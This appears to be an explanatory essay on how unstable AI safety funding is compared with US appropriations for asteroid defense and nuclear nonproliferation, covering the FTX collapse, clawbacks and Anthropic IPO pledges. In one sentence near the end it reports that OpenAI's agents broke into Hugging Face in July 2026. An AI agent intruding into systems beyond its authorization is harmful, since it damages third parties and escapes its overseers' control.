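# The volatility of AI safety funding compared with appropriated budgets for catastrophic risks

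## What money is compared, and what volatility means

AI safety research studies how to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm through misuse, malfunction or the pursuit of goals their makers did not intend. Private donors, governments and the companies that train the most capable models (often called frontier labs) pay for it. Donors and companies control most of the money, and they can raise, cut or redirect it without a vote and often without a public explanation.

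The US Congress pays for work on some other catastrophic risks through annual appropriations laws. The space agency NASA searches for asteroids that might strike the Earth and studies ways to deflect them, which it calls planetary defense. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a semiautonomous agency within the Department of Energy, tries to keep nuclear materials and expertise away from terrorists and hostile states, mainly through an account named Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation (DNN). The two programs suit the comparison because they also guard against disasters that seldom or never happen, so legislators, like AI safety donors, have to pay for work with few visible results.

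Private giving to AI safety was roughly $500 million in 2025, according to grant records and funders' announcements. About $400 million of that came from Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker called Open Philanthropy until 2025. Its money comes mainly from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Several funders plan to give far more in 2026, and that year's total could pass $1 billion.

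The labs' own safety spending is much harder to estimate, because companies keep their safety budgets internal. Outsiders multiply the number of people on safety teams by an average salary, then double the result to cover benefits, offices and computing. One such estimate from a few years ago, covering OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the smaller start-up Conjecture, came to $32 million a year, with a plausible range of $19 million to $54 million. It probably undercounted computing costs even then, and the large labs have grown enormously since. A plausible guess for today is hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

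Governments contribute less, roughly tens of millions of dollars a year per national program. Britain announced £100 million in April 2023 for the taskforce that became its AI Security Institute. The US National Science Foundation planned a $20 million research program over 2023 and 2024. A quarter of that money came from Open Philanthropy, so public and private funding partly overlap.

NASA's planetary defense budget is now smaller than private giving to AI safety. It was $296.7 million in fiscal year 2024, according to NASA's *FY 2026 President's Budget Request Summary* (2025). (A US fiscal year starts on 1 October and is named for the calendar year in which it ends.) *You just saved NASA's budget* (Kiraly, 2026) reports that for fiscal 2026 Congress gave $300 million to NEO Surveyor alone, a space telescope that will look for hazardous asteroids. NASA had asked for another $38 million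 for the rest of its planetary defense work, so the total is probably about $340 million. The budget for nuclear nonproliferation is several times larger. The Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation account is $2.37 billion in fiscal 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues* (2026).

### Four ways that funding can be unstable

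People who call a field's funding unstable may mean that the total rises and falls, that particular recipients lose their funding, that funders keep changing what the money is for, or that payments come late. These problems often occur together, but any of them can occur alone.

Suppose six researchers build tests for deception in language models and live on a single grant of $1.2 million a year, while the field as a whole receives $500 million. A large donor's shares then lose value, and it stops supporting a set of advocacy organizations, cutting the field's total to $400 million. The six researchers are unaffected because their own funder still pays on schedule for the same work.

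Suppose instead that the total stays at $500 million, but the group's funder declines to renew and gives the $1.2 million to another team that builds the same kind of test. The group closes, but a chart of the field's total spending shows no change.

A change of purpose can be just as hard to see from outside. Suppose the funder renews the grant in full and pays on time, on condition that the group drops its deception tests and instead measures whether models can help write malicious software. All six people keep their jobs, but their original research stops half finished.

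Finally, the funder may change only the payment date. A transfer due in January arrives in June. The group has two months of reserves, so it misses its payroll in March and loses two researchers to better-paid jobs. The annual accounts don't show the delay, because they still record $1.2 million for the same group and work.

Federal budgets also undergo shifts and delays. For fiscal 2027, NNSA requested 1% more for the DNN account as a whole, but within it proposed a 26% cut to Global Material Security, which secures nuclear and radiological material abroad and works against smuggling, and a 29% rise for counterterrorism and emergency response. NNSA attributes the cut partly to money left over from fiscal 2026, when Congress gave the subprogram more than the agency had requested, so the work may shrink less than the request suggests. Money can also arrive late, as it did when Congress let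 funding lapse for 42 days in 2025, from 1 October through 11 November, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of Continuing Appropriations for FY2026 (Division A of P.L. 119-37)*.

A proposed budget cut may do damage that doesn't show up in the enacted totals. In May 2025 the White House budget office proposed to cut NASA's science budget by 47%; Congress eventually cut it by 1%. Kiraly, who directs government relations at the Planetary Society, which campaigned against the cuts, reports that in the meantime roughly 4,000 NASA employees accepted an offer to resign with pay. He also reports that uncertainty over funding led aerospace companies to lay off thousands of workers or move them to other projects. The resignations were part of a wider drive to shrink the federal workforce, so the budget threat explains only part of the loss.

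Volatility is how widely the yearly proportional changes in a funding series vary around their average. Downside volatility counts only the falls. The distinction matters for a field that has grown quickly, because a jump from $100 million to $300 million raises volatility without causing job losses. If both measures are calculated from a field's yearly totals, they reflect the donor's lost $100 million in the example above, but not the group that closed, the group that had to change its subject or the five-month wait for a transfer. Measuring what recipients experience requires records of each recipient's income, which are much less complete.

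### Permission, promise and payment

An appropriation is a law that lets a federal agency spend a stated sum for a stated purpose. The Constitution bars the Treasury from paying out money without one. According to *Appropriations Duration of Availability* (Aherne, 2024), an agency with an appropriation first takes on an obligation, such as by signing a contract or awarding a grant, and the payment, called an outlay, comes afterwards, sometimes in a later year.

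An authorization is also a law, but it provides no money. It creates a program, gives an agency a task, or recommends a level of funding. By itself it can achieve little, as the asteroid search shows. In 2005 Congress ordered NASA to find at least 90% of near-Earth objects 140 meters or larger by 2020. The law specified no funding (Dreier 2019, *How NASA's Planetary Defense Budget Grew By More Than 4000%*), and by January 2019 NASA and its partners had found only about 40% of these objects.

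Congress can also appropriate money without a current authorization, although the rules of both chambers discourage it. NASA's most recent authorization act covered funding only through fiscal 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), but Congress has appropriated billions of dollars to the agency every year since.

Authorization and appropriations bills can differ widely in their figures for the same agency. For fiscal 2027, the House Armed Services Committee approved a bill that would authorize $32.80 billion for NNSA, while the House Appropriations Committee's bill would provide $27.07 billion. Neither figure is law yet, but treating the authorization as the budget would overstate the proposed funding by $5.73 billion.

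For private grants, a commitment is money that a funder has promised to a grantee, and a disbursement is money that it has paid. The nearest federal equivalents are the obligation and the outlay, but a signed federal contract generally creates a legal duty to pay, while a donor's announcement may create none. When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, it left researchers with unpaid promises from its charitable fund. A bankrupt donor's estate may also try to recover money already disbursed, which is known as a clawback.

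Whether a series records commitments or payments also affects how volatile it looks. If a donor announces $30 million in one year and pays it out in equal payments over three, a record of commitments shows a spike followed by two years of nothing, while a record of payments shows $10 million each year. The same difference appears in federal accounting. Aherne notes that budget scorekeepers generally count an appropriation in full in the first year an agency may use it, even if the agency has several years to do so, and count outlays in the years when the payments occur. A fair comparison has to use commitments for both AI safety funding and appropriated budgets, or payments for both.

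### What "multi-year" federal money means

Congress votes a new sum for NASA and for NNSA each year, and usually does not fund even long projects, such as a space telescope, several years ahead. The word "multi-year" generally does not mean that it has done so.

It often describes the period of availability, the time within which an agency may obligate the money. Appropriations come as one-year funds, as multi-year funds with a fixed end date, or as "no-year" funds that stay available until the agency has used them up. The fiscal 2026 act, as printed in the Congressional Record (2026), provides $7.25 billion for NASA's science account, which includes planetary defense, "to remain available until September 30, 2027." NASA may obligate this two-year money during fiscal 2026 or fiscal 2027, but it is still the sum for fiscal 2026, and the agency needs another appropriation for fiscal 2027. Aherne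 notes that a two-year period of availability generally does not mean that Congress provides money every second year.

Longer availability gives an agency some protection against a late appropriation, because the agency may be able to keep a project going with unspent money from an earlier year. It gives almost no protection if the next appropriation is smaller.

"Multi-year" can also refer to a projection. NASA's fiscal 2026 request included a table running to fiscal 2030, with planetary defense at $304.2 million in 2026, $346.3 million in 2027 and $81.0 million in 2028. Nearly all of the projected fall comes from NEO Surveyor, whose costs drop once the telescope is built. Such a table is an executive-branch plan and commits neither Congress nor the next president's budget. Congress has already departed from the plan for NEO Surveyor, providing $300 million for fiscal 2026 when the request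 was $266.3 million. For fiscal 2027 the table projected $305.5 million for the telescope, while a congressional committee's bill has $283.7 million, according to AGU (2026), a society of Earth and space scientists.

An annual appropriations act normally funds one designated fiscal year. Advance appropriations are a true exception, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Advance Appropriations, Forward Funding, and Advance Funding*, because they become available one or more fiscal years after the year the act covers.

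Two months into fiscal 2027, the managers of both comparison programs do not know how much they will have to spend for the year. The fiscal year began on 1 October 2026, and by 30 November none of the 12 annual spending bills had become law, according to IBTimes UK's *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline*. Agencies are working under a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that holds funding at fiscal 2026 levels until 11 December, according to the Peter G. Peterson Foundation. Trapnell (2026), in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*, quotes a member of the Senate Appropriations Committee who expects another stopgap lasting into February or March.

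### What counts as AI safety funding

For planetary defense and nonproliferation, a line in a federal budget table largely determines what to count, although the Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation (DNN) account also includes about $530 million for counterterrorism and emergency response in fiscal 2026. AI safety has no such line, so every total depends on someone's judgment about what to include.

For this comparison, AI safety means work aimed at preventing severe harm from advanced AI. It includes technical research on making systems reliable and controllable, tests of whether models have dangerous abilities, research on policy for such risks, and the training programs and organizations that support this work. It excludes research on fairness, privacy and effects on jobs, which matter for other reasons and have other funders. It also excludes the ordinary cost of making a commercial product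 behave well, though this boundary is the hardest to draw. For example, training models on human ratings of their answers made chatbots both better behaved and easier to sell, so a lab could reasonably book the expense as safety or as product development.

Two estimates of AI safety funding in 2024 differ widely. A projection that included the labs' own teams and a share of the British taskforce's money reached $189 million. A later count, based mainly on grant records and without the labs' internal spending, came to $111 million. Scope explains some of the gap. Much of the rest was forecasting error, as the projection expected $80 million from Open Philanthropy and the count found $63.6 million. Neither total includes university research. One rough argument holds that academic work on related problems is worth about as much as everything the specialized donors fund, even after a heavy discount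 for being only partly relevant. Including it at that value would roughly double the donors' total and make the field look far less dependent on them.

Double counting inflates totals. The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants to individuals and new projects, received $3.1 million from Open Philanthropy in 2023. A tally of every funder's grants counts such money when the large donor gives it and again when the small fund passes it on.

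These differences matter most when comparing figures from different years. The 2024 count includes $63.6 million for Open Philanthropy, and the 2025 estimate includes about $400 million for the same organization under its new name. Its giving certainly grew, but part of the apparent sixfold rise comes from a wider definition, because the later figure adds together all the public grants from two of its funds, one of which covers global catastrophic risks in general. Volatility calculated from these two numbers would partly reflect the change in counting method.

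## How the collapse of FTX reached AI safety researchers

The FTX Future Fund opened in February 2022 and lasted less than ten months. It was meant to support work on humanity's long-term prospects, including AI safety and protection against pandemics. Most of its money came from Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX. The fund aimed to spend between $100 million and $1 billion in its first year (Howcroft, 2023, *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment*).

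By June 2022 the FTX Future Fund had spent $132 million on 262 grants and investments, according to archived copies of its website. By September the website gave a total of $160 million (Reevely, 2023, *U of T prepares to return FTX research grant of nearly US$500K*). AI safety accounted for perhaps a fifth of this. One estimate of AI safety funding, based on the fund's own list of grants, is $32 million between February and August 2022. It leaves out later grants because recipients had to return many of them.

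The fund gave money away quickly. It let selected outsiders, known as regrantors, award grants on their own initiative with limited oversight. They supported many AI safety researchers who worked without the backing of a university or company.

FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. Bankman-Fried had used billions of dollars of customers' money to cover losses at his trading firm, Alameda Research, and he is now serving a 25-year sentence for fraud. The Future Fund's staff resigned the same day according to Howcroft, or a day earlier according to Fortune (2022). In their resignation letter, *The FTX Future Fund team has resigned*, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues told grantees that they could no longer process grants and that the fund would probably fail to honor many of its commitments.

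### Promises that the fund never paid

Korbinian Kettnaker began a PhD in the philosophy of computer science at Cambridge in October 2022. He needed about £45,000 a year for fees and living costs, and the Future Fund had awarded him $158,000. The money had not arrived when FTX failed. Howcroft reports that his college gave him until 31 January 2023 to find another source. He found none, asked the college to hold his place, and left on 1 February. His subject is at most related to AI safety, but a safety researcher with an unpaid award would have been in the same position.

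It is unclear how much the fund had promised to AI safety researchers without paying. The totals on its website seem to mix payments with commitments. For example, the fund promised $250,000 to a biochemist at the University of Ottawa, and the university would not tell Reevely's publication whether he had received it. Some losses would not appear in a list of grants. One person reportedly quit a job and moved to another country on the assumption that FTX money would continue, then had to pay to move back.

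### How a bankruptcy estate can recover a grant

Researchers who had already received money did not know whether they could keep it. In February 2023, FTX's new managers asked recipients of contributions from the company or its executives to return the money by the end of the month, and warned that they might sue those who refused. The managers did not mention the Future Fund by name in the request.

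When a company files for bankruptcy, its property forms an estate, which its managers or a trustee must use to pay its creditors. The managers or trustee can also ask the court to cancel certain payments the company made before filing. This stops a failing company from favoring a few recipients at the expense of its other creditors.

One of these powers lets the estate recover "preferences," which are payments that an insolvent company made to a creditor, for a debt it already owed, in the 90 days before it filed for bankruptcy (U.S. Department of Justice, *Civil Resource Manual 58 Avoidance Powers*). For payments to insiders, such as the company's directors, the period is one year. In FTX's case, the 90 days began on 13 August 2022.

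Grantees focused on that date, but the preference rule fits grants poorly because a gift normally does not repay a debt. The rule on fraudulent transfers put them at greater risk. Under section 548 of the Bankruptcy Code, it reaches back two years from the filing, so it covered every grant the Future Fund paid. Bankruptcy law also lets an estate use state law, which often reaches back about four years.

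A transfer can count as fraudulent even if the recipient did nothing wrong. The estate can prove either actual fraud, meaning that the company made the transfer with intent to hinder, delay or defraud its creditors, or constructive fraud, which requires no bad intent. For constructive fraud, the estate has to show that the company received less than "reasonably equivalent value" in exchange and was insolvent at the time or met a similar test, such as having too little capital left for its business.

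Suppose a small research group received $200,000 on 1 June 2022 and had spent it all on salaries by October. The preference rule doesn't apply, because the payment was made more than 90 days before FTX filed for bankruptcy. But it was made within two years of the filing, and the group gave FTX nothing that its creditors could use. If FTX was insolvent in June, the estate has a plausible claim for the full $200,000, even though the money is gone.

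According to the American Bankruptcy Institute's *The Trustees Power to Avoid Fraudulent Transfers*, the estate must prove insolvency on the balance of the evidence, and intent to defraud by the stricter standard of clear and convincing evidence. Insolvency in 2022 was probably not hard to argue, given the billions of dollars missing from customers' accounts.

FTX's administrators sued to recover philanthropic spending. The Block's *FTX administrators file to recover $71M from its philanthropic and life science* describes their suit over money that passed through the FTX Foundation and Latona, a Bahamas organization, to life sciences companies. They argued that Bankman-Fried had made these gifts and investments to win goodwill and political influence for himself, and that the companies that supplied the money got little in return.

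Charities had several possible defenses, but the most obvious, the statute's exception for charitable contributions, was of little use. It protects some contributions, such as those of up to 15% of the donor's gross annual income, from claims of constructive fraud. But it covers only gifts by natural persons, and the FTX money came largely from companies. It also does not cover claims of actual fraud.

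A recipient that acted in good faith may also keep a payment up to the value of what it gave in return. A contractor who delivered a report might use this defense. A charity that spent a donation on its own mission had a weaker case, although some grantees argued that the donor had wanted to buy the research itself. People who received their grants through another charity had a further possible defense as later recipients of the money.

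By 2024 charities also had a practical argument against repaying their grants. Under its recovery plan, FTX expected to pay ordinary creditors more than they had claimed. A recipient that returns a canceled payment can sometimes become a creditor for the same sum, so a charity might in principle have returned its grant and then received it back. It was uncertain whether a court would accept such a claim from a charity that had given nothing in exchange for the grant, and a settlement could waive the claim.

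Under section 546 of the Bankruptcy Code, the estate generally had to sue within two years of the court's order for relief. When a company files voluntarily, the filing itself counts as that order, so the deadline fell in November 2024. After two years of uncertainty, recipients whom the estate had not sued could generally keep their grants without fear of a claim under these rules.

### What recipients returned

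The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that does theoretical research on making advanced AI systems safe, received $1.25 million from the FTX Foundation in 2022. In *Funding from FTX* (2022), ARC said the money belonged morally, "if not legally," to FTX's customers or creditors. It set the money aside and returned it in 2024, minus legal and administrative expenses. ARC called the decision straightforward for itself, because most of the grant was unspent and other supporters were willing to replace it. It acknowledged that the question was harder for organizations that had already spent their grants and were less likely to raise more.

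Effective Ventures, a pair of charities, one American and one British, made the largest known repayment by a charity close to the field. It housed many projects of effective altruism, a movement that looks for the ways of giving that do the most good. Its *EV updates* reports a payment to FTX's estate of $26,786,503, equal to everything the two charities had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022.

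Most of this was not AI safety money. According to a forum discussion that Habryka started about the court filings, most of the American charity's share of about $22.5 million had gone to the Centre for Effective Altruism, which supports the movement's community, and Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors. About $750,000 was for the Long-Term Future Fund. In return, the estate gave up its claim to about $2.7 million from 2018 and 2019, against which the charity probably had better defenses.

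Effective Ventures promised that new donations would not pay for the settlement, so the Long-Term Future Fund did not have to cancel grants to cover it. Effective Ventures also decided to turn its projects into independent organizations, partly because the FTX affair had shown the drawbacks of keeping them in one organization. It expected the process to take one to two years.

The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, did not settle as quickly. FTX had sent it at least $6.5 million in 2022, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTX Moves to Subpoena AI Safety Group for Donation Information* (2023). On 25 October 2023, nearly a year after the bankruptcy, FTX's managers asked the court for a subpoena to obtain records of the payments. They claimed that the center had rejected an earlier request, according to PYMNTS's *FTX Seeks Answers on Sam Bankman-Fried’s Payment to AI Nonprofit*. The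 payments ran from May to September 2022, so only the later ones fell within the 90-day period, but the fraudulent-transfer rule could apply to all of them.

By Howcroft's count, universities had received more than $13 million from the Future Fund for research projects across all subjects, including grants of over $100,000 each to at least 20 researchers at leading universities. The University of Toronto decided to return its full $492,119 grant, according to Reevely. The grant was for a platform that collects academics' forecasts of how social programs will turn out.

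Many smaller recipients waited to find out whether they would have to return their grants. Mark Felger, a bankruptcy lawyer, told Howcroft in April 2023 that about a dozen people with grants of $100,000 to $2 million had contacted him, and that none of those he had spoken to had received a formal demand. The cost of litigation probably protected the smallest grantees. In the Effective Ventures settlement, FTX's managers conceded that suing many of the people the charity had passed money to would cost more than it was worth. A freelance researcher who had received $33,000 tried for months to return the unspent fifth and got no reply.

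The money that charities returned made little difference to FTX's customers. The estate began repaying customers in February 2025 and could distribute as much as $16.5 billion, according to Fortune (2025). The Effective Ventures settlement equals less than 0.2% of that sum. Customers still missed the later rise in cryptocurrency prices, because the estate valued their holdings at their prices when FTX went bankrupt.

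### Lost plans and crowded funds

AI safety almost certainly lost more from the end of the fund's future giving than from the grants that researchers returned or never received. The lost future giving is also much harder to measure, because it depends on what the fund would have done. If AI safety had kept its one-fifth share, the fund's target of $100 million to $1 billion a year would have meant $20 million to $200 million a year for the field.

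The fund's actual pace is a better guide. It awarded an estimated $32 million to AI safety in about six months, or a little over $60 million a year. That rate may be too high, since a new fund can give unusually fast at first, or too low, since the fund had hoped to grow. A review of effective altruism funding in late 2023 put the loss across all the movement's causes at several hundred million dollars a year, compared with what people had expected a year earlier. Those expectations depended on a fortune that was partly stolen, so it is debatable whether the field ever had this money to lose.

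Researchers who might have applied to the Future Fund had to look elsewhere, often to much smaller funds. In September 2023 the Long-Term Future Fund reported that it was $450,000 a month short for the next six months. It gave out $6.67 million in 2023, or about $556,000 a month, so the shortfall was about 80% of its average monthly giving. Its median AI safety grant is about $25,000, so the missing money would pay for about 18 such grants a month.

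Lightspeed Grants, a new program with $5 million for its first round, received about 600 applications. By July 2023, grantmakers in AI alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) were reportedly short of money for promising applicants. For several years before, they had more often complained of too few good projects.

The collapse of FTX only partly explains the Long-Term Future Fund's gap. Open Philanthropy also stopped supporting the fund directly and offered instead to match other people's donations, up to $3.5 million. The number of applicants was growing as well. By rough estimates, 20 people worked full time on technical AI safety at the end of 2016 and 300 in September 2022. Open Philanthropy was also short of staff, with one grantmaker working mainly on technical AI safety in September 2023, so some good proposals would have waited even if it had unlimited money.

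### How much the field lost

Other large donors did not make up for the loss of the Future Fund in 2023 or 2024. Open Philanthropy gave about $46 million to AI safety in 2023 and $63.6 million in 2024. But giving by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mainly distributes Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn's money, fell from about $30 million to $13.2 million. The Long-Term Future Fund gave roughly $4 million each year. Together the three gave about $80 million in 2023 and $81 million in 2024, though these totals count a little of the money twice.

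If the Future Fund had continued at about $60 million a year, it would have given more than Open Philanthropy in 2023 and nearly as much in 2024. It would have raised the three donors' combined total by about three-quarters. This comparison is rough, but the gap seems too large for errors in the estimates to explain.

Some newer sources replaced part of the lost funding. The 2024 count of $111 million includes $10 million from the National Science Foundation's program, $9.9 million in grants from OpenAI, an estimated $5 million from the Future of Life Institute and $3 million from a fund that AI companies had set up. Together these come to about $28 million, less than half of what the Future Fund might have given. They were also poor substitutes for some applicants. The National Science Foundation's program, for example, was open only to universities and nonprofits in the United States, so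 an independent researcher could not apply alone.

The case that the field shrank is weaker. A July 2023 forecast estimated that the main donors connected to effective altruism would give about 30% less to AI safety that year than in 2022, but it probably underestimated Open Philanthropy's giving. The Future Fund had been giving for only a few months, and much of its $32 million had already paid for research by the time it closed. Without the collapse, AI safety funding would probably have grown faster for about two years. By 2025, when private giving reached roughly $500 million, the missing $60 million a year would have been a small part of the total.

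That recovery came too late for some of the people affected in 2022. Kettnaker had about eleven weeks to replace $158,000 and could not. ARC could give up $1.25 million because other donors were ready to replace it.

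## Dependence on a few donors whose wealth is in technology shares

Moskovitz and Tuna, the largest donors to AI safety, fund Coefficient Giving through Good Ventures, a foundation they started in 2011. According to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), the organization directed over $1 billion to all its causes in 2025, including over $200 million from other donors. Good Ventures therefore supplied roughly four-fifths of the total. Its share of the AI safety money may be higher, because Coefficient has raised much of the money from other donors for global health.

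Longview Philanthropy mostly advises rich donors on where to give. Macroscopic Ventures, a Swiss nonprofit, supports work on AI misuse, the welfare of AI systems and cooperation between them, and also invests for profit. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns about a quarter of OpenAI, made no AI safety grants in 2025 but is giving in 2026. Its program covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI's effects on young people as well as model safety.

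Estimated giving to AI safety, in millions of dollars:

| Funder | 2025 | 2026 (expected) | Main source of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 400 | 1,000 | Moskovitz and Tuna |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 350 | Donors it advises |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 30 | Jaan Tallinn |
| Macroscopic Ventures | 30 | 100 | Its own capital |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | Its stake in OpenAI |
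| Six smaller funders | 29 | 50 | Various |
| Total | 554 | 1,780 | |

### How concentrated the money is

Coefficient accounts for about 72% of the 2025 total and 56% of the total expected for 2026. The Herfindahl index also reflects how the other funders divide the rest. It is the sum of the squares of each funder's share of the total, so a field with a single funder scores 1 and a field with ten equal funders scores 0.10. Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equal-sized funders that would produce the same score.

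The index is 0.54 for 2025, which means the field was about as concentrated as one with 1.8 equal funders. Coefficient's share of 0.722 contributes 0.521, Longview adds 0.012 and everyone else together 0.008. For 2026 the index is 0.38, equivalent to 2.6 equal funders. Coefficient contributes 0.316, Longview 0.039, the OpenAI Foundation 0.020 and the rest 0.004.

This improvement depends heavily on two uncertain figures. Longview's $350 million is roughly double the $177 million it moved in the first half of 2026. The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million is a guess based on the $130 million in grants it had announced and its plans for all causes. If Longview moved nothing after June, and the OpenAI Foundation is excluded because much of its program falls outside AI safety, Coefficient's share for 2026 is 74% and the index is 0.57, slightly higher than in 2025. Those assumptions are too harsh,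 but they show how uncertain the improvement is.

The 2025 figure is more reliable. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) puts the organization's own AI safety total for that year at $351 million, which would lower the index only to 0.51.

Double counting makes the field look less concentrated than it is, because one donor's money can appear under two names. For example, Coefficient has given money to BlueDot Impact, a training organization that now makes small grants of its own. Lightcone Commons, a new grant program among the six smaller funders, started with money from Tallinn, Moskovitz and others. But the table also leaves out governments, AI companies and most individual donors, and including them would lower the concentration index.

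The makeup of an organization's own income matters more to it than the field's concentration index. By one estimate from January 2025, many AI safety organizations received about 80% of their budgets from Good Ventures through Open Philanthropy. If a new donor supports other groups, the field's funding becomes less concentrated, but these organizations remain just as dependent on Good Ventures.

### Why more donors may not mean independent donors

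Adding donors steadies a field's income only if they don't all cut their giving at the same time. Suppose that every funder's giving has the same volatility, σ, and that the changes in any two funders' giving have the same correlation, ρ. A correlation of 0 means that their changes are unrelated, and a correlation of 1 means that they move in lockstep. If H is the Herfindahl index, the volatility of total giving is:

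σ × √(H + (1 − H)ρ)

If each funder's giving has a volatility of 40% and the funders are uncorrelated, the fall in the index from 0.54 to 0.38 lowers the volatility of the total from 29% to 25%. If their correlation is 0.8, the same fall lowers it only from 38% to 37%. The value of 0.8 is an illustration, because these donors' records are too short to measure the real correlation, but there are good reasons to expect it to be well above zero.

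Several of these donors invested in Anthropic. Tallinn led its first large funding round, announced in May 2021, and Moskovitz, Macroscopic (then called the Center for Emerging Risk Research) and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt also took part. Schmidt and his wife finance Schmidt Sciences, another of the six smaller funders. It is unclear how much of their stakes the investors have kept. Moskovitz and Tuna moved theirs into a nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting personally, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. Any grants from that nonprofit would still depend on Anthropic's share price.

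The funders also share people and ideas. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* notes that Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. The OpenAI Foundation hired one of Coefficient's program leaders to run its work on disease, and the two organizations exchange views. New donors from Anthropic may let Coefficient or Longview choose their grants. If these advisers turn against a line of research, several donors could drop it within a short time.

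### How a fall in AI shares would reach a grantee

Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 at $83 a share. The sale raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The shares first traded at $111.50. *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark* (Faridi, 2026) reports that they closed at $81.91 on 24 November, the fourth day of trading, down 27% from the first trade.

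Anthropic's seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their equity, which KSL values at $112 billion at the listing price. The same shares were worth about $150 billion at the first trade and $110 billion four trading days later. That $40 billion drop is about 70 times what private donors gave to AI safety in 2025. The founders had not yet donated these shares, so no charity lost a grant, but the drop shows how uncertain the eventual sum is. In February, when investors valued the company at $380 billion, the pledges were worth about $38 billion. Dagens PS's *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet* reports that the pledges are voluntary and that the founders can revoke them.

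Many of Anthropic's 5,300 employees have pledged shares as well. The company adds three shares for each one that longer-serving staff donate and one for each that newer staff donate, according to UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*. The site cites a TechCrunch estimate that staff may have pledged about $23 billion and that the company's match could come to about $53 billion. Because the match is in shares rather than dollars, it loses value along with the employee's donation if the share price falls. If a longer-serving employee gives 10,000 shares and Anthropic adds 30,000, the combined gift is worth $3.32 million at $83 a share, but $1.66 million if the price halves before the transfer.

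Anthropic has also assigned 5% of its shares to a new Public Benefit Fund. The fund's nearly 850 million shares were worth about $70 billion at the price on 24 November. Its stake may grow by another two percentage points if the share price passes about $124.50. A 50% rise from the listing price could therefore roughly double the fund's value, while a 50% fall would halve it. It is uncertain how much will go to AI safety, and the fund's first commitment was $200 million to study how AI affects workers.

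Most of this money can't reach charities yet. A lock-up generally prevents people who held shares before the listing from selling them freely. It lasts up to 180 days for most of them, or until about mid-May 2027, and up to 365 days for the co-founders and other large holders, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Employees who are not founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings from the first day. The founders' lock-up also has exceptions. The Straits Times' *Anthropic falls below US$83 IPO price in swift reversal after record listing* reports that Dario and Daniela Amodei each sold more than $280 million of shares to the banks running the sale a day after the debut. But many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares before spring, so they bear any fall in the price until then.

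Some staff will probably give through donor-advised funds. The donor transfers shares to a charity that manages the account, usually takes a tax deduction at once, and later recommends which organizations should receive the money. Unlike a revocable pledge, the transfer is final. If the charity keeps the shares instead of selling them on arrival, the account loses value when their price falls. US law sets no deadline for passing the money on, so AI safety groups might wait years for it after the donor transfers the shares.

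A fall in OpenAI's value would take longer to become visible. The OpenAI Foundation's stake of about 26% was worth roughly $220 billion in June, according to AI Coachella Valley (2026), based on the price investors paid in a private funding round in March. Mint's *Anthropic shares crash below IPO price of $83 after record Nasdaq debut* reports that OpenAI has filed confidentially for a listing but doesn't plan to go public before 2027. Until it lists, the stake has no daily market price. The foundation might look just as rich for months after a crash, yet struggle to find buyers if it needed to sell shares to pay for grants.

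Older technology fortunes are less exposed. Moskovitz's comes mainly from Facebook, now Meta, which earns its money from advertising but is also spending heavily on AI. A general fall in technology shares would reduce both his fortune and Anthropic's value. In November 2026, Anthropic's shares fell during a wider technology selloff.

A safety group could keep the grants it had already received, because the money would have been earned honestly and nobody could claw it back in the way that FTX's estate clawed back grants. The trouble would start at renewal, when a group that had hired five researchers on the strength of an employee's pledge might find that the donor could pay for only two or three. It might then apply to Coefficient, but many other groups would be applying too, and Coefficient's own donors would also be poorer.

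TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* argues that money for checking AI systems would shrink just as the case for checking them grew stronger. Its example is Redwood Research, a safety group that helped investigate how OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. But Redwood's $36 million grant came from Coefficient, whose money comes mostly from Facebook, so the example is weak evidence of dependence on AI shares today.

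The argument is more persuasive as a forecast. It is based on an estimate that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and staff have about $370 billion to give away. Paying out 10% of that would provide $37 billion a year for all causes, and at a fixed payout rate, halving the share prices would halve the giving. The need for scrutiny would probably rise at the same time if a serious accident caused the crash, but not necessarily if cheaper competitors did.

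### When a donor changes its mind

A donor may also withdraw while its wealth is growing. In 2024 Good Ventures, which funded work through Open Philanthropy, stopped supporting many Republican-leaning think tanks, many think tanks outside the United States, and research on whether digital minds could have experiences. It also stopped funding organizations associated with the rationalists, a community interested in reasoning and AI risk that gathers around the website LessWrong. A shortage of money doesn't explain the decision, as Open Philanthropy's giving to AI safety rose by more than a third that year.

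Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong, had to appeal to the public in late 2024 for about $3 million to keep going for another year, and the website survived. In 2026 Lightcone's head, Oliver Habryka, announced Lightcone Commons, with Moskovitz among its first funders. Research on digital minds also found other support. Longview now runs a fund for it, and Macroscopic gives to related work. It is less clear how the think tanks fared. The known outcomes suggest that other donors can fill such gaps, but perhaps only for groups with a loyal following or a cause that another rich donor already likes.

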